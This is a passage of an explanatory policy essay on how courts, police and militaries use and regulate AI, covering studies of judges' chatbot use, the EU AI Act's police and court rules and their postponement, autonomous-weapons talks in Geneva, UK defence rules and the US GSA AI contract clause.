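Judges and their staff most often used AI for legal research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). A third of the judges permitted or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20 per cent formally banned it and nearly 18 per cent discouraged it (Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*).

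A separate report by the National Center for State Courts covered only judges known to be early adopters, so it is unsurprising that all of them used generative AI. They found AI most useful for administrative work such as planning training events and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarise long filings, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

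*Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2 December 2026) reports the newest figures on judges' use of AI, from Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts. Use had risen sharply, but only 5.5 per cent of judges systematically disclosed it. If disclosure is similarly rare elsewhere, published rulings will reveal very little about how judges use chatbots.

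### Experiments with AI as the judge

Researchers have also tested what happens when a language model decides the case itself. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

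GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, while the reverse was true of the judges' decisions. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent on them. The judges also knew that nobody would go to prison. Running GPT-4o many times gives a more precise result, but only for one model on one case, and many runs of one program are not equivalent to a panel of independent judges.

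*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares several models with judges on criminal sentencing. Nobody knows the correct sentence for a given crime, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers suggest that, with the right prompts, models can sentence more accurately than people.

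That conclusion goes too far, because the measure rewards a model for staying close to the judges' average. Suppose three judges choose two, four and nine years for the same crime. Their average is five years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.7 years. A model that chose six years would differ by only one, but if two years was the just sentence, only the first judge would be right. The result is better evidence of consistency, which has value of its own, since a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is free that day.

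GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models reason much better, which should reduce plain legal mistakes. A model that can search a database can also look up a case instead of guessing its name. But better reasoning cannot settle whether sympathy should affect a judgment. If models learn from the same past decisions, they may also become more consistent with each other without becoming fairer.

### Is a stricter judge a better one?

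In the war crimes case, GPT-4o followed the usual official description of an appeals judge's job more closely than the judges in the experiment did. Precedent lets people know in advance what the law requires, and a defendant's likeability has little to do with whether a lower court applied the law correctly.

Posner and Saran disagree, arguing in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their work, that human judgment contributes something AI cannot replicate and that courts should use AI to support judges rather than copy them. Posner said in a later lecture that AI was unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. One argument for their position is that precedents can be wrong or produce a result that the judges who wrote them never imagined. A judge who feels sympathy for a defendant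 may look harder for such a flaw.

Whether sympathy should affect a ruling depends on how much discretion the law gives the judge. At sentencing, a judge may lawfully show mercy to a defendant who is young or ill, and a model that ignored those facts would do the job badly. When a statute sets a filing deadline with no exceptions, a judge who extends it for a likeable person treats everyone else unfairly. An experiment on one appeal cannot show whether a model would distinguish between these cases.

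OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general-purpose assistant, not a judge, so it is misleading to treat the model's strictness as a design choice. Its adherence to precedent may reflect the legal writing it learned from, and the next version may not have the same tendency.

Some judges have proposed a more limited use, asking a chatbot what ordinary people understand a word in a statute to mean. Supporters hope this would make interpretation more objective. Pruss and Allen reject that idea in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. They are right to be sceptical, because the judge still chooses the model, the wording of the question and how much weight to give the answer. A judge who dislikes the first answer can rephrase the question, and readers will not know unless the opinion reports every attempt.

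### The American and English guidance

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, after the Neals and Wingate orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to Grassley as a set of general suggestions. Under the guidance, judges should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases to AI, and should take extreme care when using it on novel legal questions. Users should independently verify everything it produces and remain accountable for the result. They should also consider whether to disclose their use, but they don't have to disclose it.

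Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*). Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought Neals had overreacted by banning AI and that courts would gain more by learning to use it. Wingate's requirement to print every cited case is a better remedy than a ban because it catches invented citations whether a person or an AI wrote them, though it would still miss an argument that a summary left out.

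New York may write a similar principle into law. A bill introduced by state senator Michelle Hinchey would forbid judges to use fabricated legal authority in their decisions (Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026)). Despite the article's headline, a judge could still use a chatbot and comply by checking its citations.

The current guidance for England and Wales, published online as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), covers judges, clerks and other support staff. It accepts AI for administrative tasks and for summarising long texts, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis (Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*). American federal judges and their staff use AI for research more than for anything else.

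English judges also have an approved tool. The justice minister Sackman (2025), in *Courts*, told Parliament that they had received secure versions of Microsoft Copilot after an assessment of the data protection risks. A secure version protects confidential papers, but it does not make the answers more accurate. In its October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the judiciary promises "strict safeguards and robust testing" and says that AI will support judges' decisions without replacing them.

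Outsiders can check very little of how judges use chatbots. Anyone can look up the cases a judge cites, and court administrators could do so routinely for a random sample of decisions. But the English guidance does not generally require judges to describe the research behind a judgment, and the American guidance leaves disclosure to the judge. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a judge studied the evidence or relied on a chatbot's summary of it.

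Chambers could keep a record of their prompts and the chatbot's answers, much as California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report. Judges would object that this exposes their private deliberations, which courts protect so that judges can test ideas freely. A reviewer within the judiciary could read a sample of the records in confidence and publish only how often staff used AI for forbidden tasks or failed to correct its errors.

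## What public law requires of military, police and court AI

Judges in England and the US federal courts use chatbots mainly under guidance that their own institutions wrote. The European Union went further in 2024 by adopting a statute, the AI Act. The Act bans a few police uses of AI, puts detailed duties on the makers and users of many other police and court systems, and exempts the military. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act also applies to makers based outside the EU, so American suppliers that sell there have to comply.

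### Why armies are outside the Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers also thought international law was better suited to regulating the use of force. A European army could therefore build its own version of Lavender without breaking the Act.

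The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of which organisation uses it. If an army lends its facial recognition system to the police for a football match, the Act covers the police use. A private contractor that works purely on national security is exempt. Governments can exploit this boundary, because preventing a terrorist attack can be either police work or national security work, and a ministry that wants fewer rules has a reason to call it national security. A court could reject that label, but only if someone found out about the system and brought a case.

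### Police uses that the Act bans or limits

The Act generally forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This usually means running live camera pictures through facial recognition software to identify the people in them. National law can allow it for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life
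- locating a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

The ban would not have prevented the wrongful arrests in Detroit and St Louis, where police compared a recorded picture with stored photographs. The Act classes that kind of search as high-risk, so it is legal under conditions. One is that police may not rely solely on a match to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. The American idea that a match is only an investigative lead thus becomes a statutory duty. But because of the word "solely", police may still act on a match combined with other evidence, a gap that Detroit's settlement tried to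 close by restricting line-ups.

The Act also bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, such as their debts or where they live. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. The maker of a tool like COMPAS could argue that the ban doesn't cover the tool because it also counts earlier arrests, but the Act would still class it as high-risk.

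### The duties for high-risk systems

The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. For police, they include assessing how reliable evidence is, estimating the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during an investigation. For courts, they include helping a judge to research and interpret the facts and the law. The list does not name programs that draft police reports, so whether a product like Draft One is high-risk would depend on whether it also evaluates evidence or profiles people.

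Under the Act, the maker of a high-risk system, called its provider, must test it, document it, write instructions and manage its risks, including those of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use that falls outside the intended purpose but that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider tells customers, in its advertising as well as its instructions. A company therefore cannot advertise a program to detectives and then rely on small print that limits it to office work.

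Deployers must follow the system's instructions for use, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people with the authority and support to oversee it. The provider must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

These duties leave much to interpretation. The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. A force that gave one sergeant 240 summaries in a shift would probably be failing to support its overseer, but a regulator would have to argue this from the Act's general wording.

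For facial recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the rule disproportionate. Even when the rule applies, the two people do not have to check any evidence other than the face.

### An office chatbot used to rank suspects

Suppose a police force in an EU country buys a chatbot to draft emails and summarise meetings. The supplier's instructions and advertising mention only office work. A detective then pastes in the files on 12 people and asks the chatbot to rank them by how likely they are to have committed a series of burglaries.

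The chatbot is not high-risk when the force buys it, because its intended purpose is office work. The supplier therefore has no duty under the high-risk rules to plan for misuse, however easy this misuse would be to foresee. The force also does not yet have the duty to follow the instructions that applies to deployers of high-risk systems. So the two provisions that seem most relevant to use outside a product's design do not apply to a general-purpose product when they could still prevent such use.

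Ranking suspects changes the chatbot's legal status because it profiles people in a criminal investigation, which is on the high-risk list. According to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The police force would then have to assess the risks, test the chatbot's accuracy, write the technical documentation and design the human oversight. A force that did not train the model could hardly do all this, so in practice the rule would work much like a ban. That is reasonable, since nobody has tested the chatbot for ranking suspects.

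The original supplier must normally give the new provider information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Anthropic's ban on systems that suggest whom to arrest might count as such a statement. If so, a police force that breached the ban would take on the provider's duties without any right to Anthropic's help, even if Anthropic never learned of the breach.

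The force could argue that one detective's prompt was an employee's misconduct and did not change the system's purpose. That argument is plausible after a single ranking but would be hard to believe after 50, especially if managers had read the results and sent officers to the people ranked highest.

The outright ban could also apply to the chatbot, depending on what the detective asks and what the files contain. If the detective asks who will commit the next burglary, and the files contain only addresses, debts and family backgrounds, the chatbot is predicting crime from profiling alone. The ban should not apply if the detective asks who committed the earlier burglaries and the files contain phone locations and fingerprints from the burgled houses.

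### The postponement to December 2027

The bans have applied since February 2025, but most of the other duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules for policing and justice were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

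The delay also covers human oversight, the duty to follow instructions and the rule on changing a system's purpose, because all three belong to the high-risk rules. If the detective ranked the 12 suspects today using evidence from the burglaries, the force would probably not be breaking the AI Act. EU data protection law already forbids police from making purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person unless a law authorises them. But a detective who reads the ranking before making an arrest can say that a person decided.

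### The weapons talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law applies to AI in war as it does to any other means of attack, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

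The CCW's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), a preview of the meeting, reported that they planned to discuss a possible basis for a future agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to start formal negotiations.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments did not settle what the instrument will contain or whether it will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous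 weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to secure a treaty mandate to opposition from Russia and the United States.

Most governments that have taken a position want binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 such states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The UN secretary-general and the Red Cross jointly called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

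Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the Geneva result "an empty agreement". A more favourable view is that it keeps the United States and Russia in the talks. Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write a strict one among themselves without Russia's consent, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and if they also stayed out of one on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the countries most able to build them. It might still influence them indirectly by making allies reluctant to buy or host the weapons.

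A treaty on weapons that attack without a human decision might also have made little difference in Gaza or Minab. In both places the military says that people approved the targets, so Lavender and Maven could fall outside such a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, says armies already use "AI in the targeting cycle". To cover that use, governments would have to regulate how people check a recommended target, as well as whether a person makes the decision to attack.

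### The British defence ministry's own rules

Without a treaty, many of the detailed limits on military AI come from rules that defence ministries write for themselves, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The UK Ministry of Defence's equivalent, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is broader. It covers weapons, decision support, logistics planning and language models in personnel work.

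JSP 936 exempts common office tools, naming Microsoft's Copilot as an example, but only when the risk from the material they produce is low. If an officer used Copilot to rank targets, the exemption would no longer apply. For general-purpose models, this is a better test than the supplier's stated purpose because it depends on what staff do with the output. However, the officer or a supervisor still has to recognise that the risk has changed.

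Several other rules deal with departures from design. When staff use a system in a new context, they must re-examine how people control it and who is responsible. Before the ministry uses a civilian robot or drone, it must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the machine was designed for and those of war, and test how much worse the machine performs. For example, an enemy may try to deceive or jam a drone built to inspect bridges. If severe harm is occurring, staff must halt the system safely until they can manage the risk.

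JSP 936 also tells staff to identify other sources of information when a system advises an operator. At Minab, a current public map could have been one.

When the ministry repurposes older AI, the system should meet its rules "in so far as is possible", and a team that cannot comply with a requirement may adapt the requirement and manage the extra risk. Each major branch has a senior officer for responsible AI and must send one of the ministry's top officials a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence. The riskiest projects may need a minister's approval. All these people work for the ministry that wants the system, and it can rewrite the rules without a vote in Parliament.

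### Federal purchasing rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it. Many law enforcement uses count as high-impact, but agencies can waive these requirements, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. Most of the recent debate is about what the government may demand from suppliers.

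The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use. On 6 March 2026, a week after the defence department's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, GSA published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have let agencies use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but the supplier would not have to retrain its model. The draft therefore targeted usage policies and the filters that enforce them, and left most trained refusals in place.

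Companies objected strongly, and GSA published a much narrower draft in June. That draft let an agency use a model only for the purposes and work defined in its contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. The main changes since June listed in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) do not include a return to "any lawful" use. Civilian purchases through GSA therefore appear not to carry the term that Hegseth ordered for defence contracts.

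GSA's final AI contract clause overrides a supplier's policies and terms of service where they conflict, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The effect on usage policies will depend on what each agency orders. If an agency buys a chatbot to draft letters, a supplier's ban on using its AI to choose whom to arrest doesn't conflict with the contract. If the agency orders a system to decide which visa holders to investigate, it could argue that the clause overrides the same ban. A careful supplier would refuse that order or write the restriction into the contract.

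Other terms let the government suspend its use of a model at any time and require the supplier to report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens the model's guardrails, makes its output more biased or reduces its accuracy. The reporting requirement helps protect agencies whose staff rely on those guardrails, but it does not stop an agency from using the model for a new and untested task.

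The clause also requires "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, a requirement that replaced most of an earlier list of "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a better balance, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the wording broadly and pressure a supplier (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

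### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked for reports, such as those on the lethal autonomous weapons the defence department approves and deploys. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further and write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law.

In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The bill would have addressed much of Anthropic's complaint about purchased data, whichever company's model an agency used, though it did not mention language models. State legislatures have acted faster on narrower issues, as Utah and California did with AI-drafted police reports.

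### Statutes and supplier terms compared

| Source of the limit | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National regulators and courts | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | The deployer, and a regulator that inspects its records |
| JSP 936 | The defence ministry | The defence ministry | The defence ministry |
| GSA clause | The agency that buys the system | GSA | The supplier and the agency |
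| Supplier's usage policy | The supplier | The supplier, or both sides once it is part of a negotiated contract | The supplier if it hosts the system and can read the traffic; otherwise mainly the deployer |

A regulator is better placed than a supplier to enforce limits on police AI, because a supplier that enforces its terms may lose the sale and, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, may also fear a security designation. A person whom a chatbot wrongly ranks as a suspect has no contract with its supplier, but the AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator. However, each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so in some countries a police force that breaks the Act may face only an order to stop.

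Statutes are harder to change than contracts, and legislators have to change them in public. Even so, the EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months, less than a week before they were due to apply. A supplier can respond faster to a new kind of misuse by revising its policy, but it can also grant a government customer an undisclosed exception. Agency rules can change just as quickly. GSA went from "any lawful Government purpose" to a limited licence in just over three months, and it could reverse this without a vote in Congress.

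Suppliers that host their own models are better placed than regulators or the public to detect breaches. If the detective in the example typed the request into a hosted chatbot, a filter could flag it within seconds. A regulator might learn of it months later from a complaint or an inspection of the logs, or might never learn of it. The public would be even less likely to find out, because the Act puts police systems in a non-public part of the EU's register.

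However, a supplier can see only the data its customer allows. GSA's March draft included "eyes off" rules that let a supplier's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The final clause lets service companies see the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Checking whether an agency has broken the supplier's usage policy may not count as necessary.

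Legislators could combine the two by requiring a supplier that detects a serious breach to report it to a regulator. The supplier would no longer have to choose between ignoring the breach and confronting its customer, and the regulator would not have to wait for a complaint. For classified work, the regulator would need security clearance and independence from the defence ministry. The reporting duty would not help on a closed network like Claude Gov's unless the law also gave the regulator access to the customer's logs.
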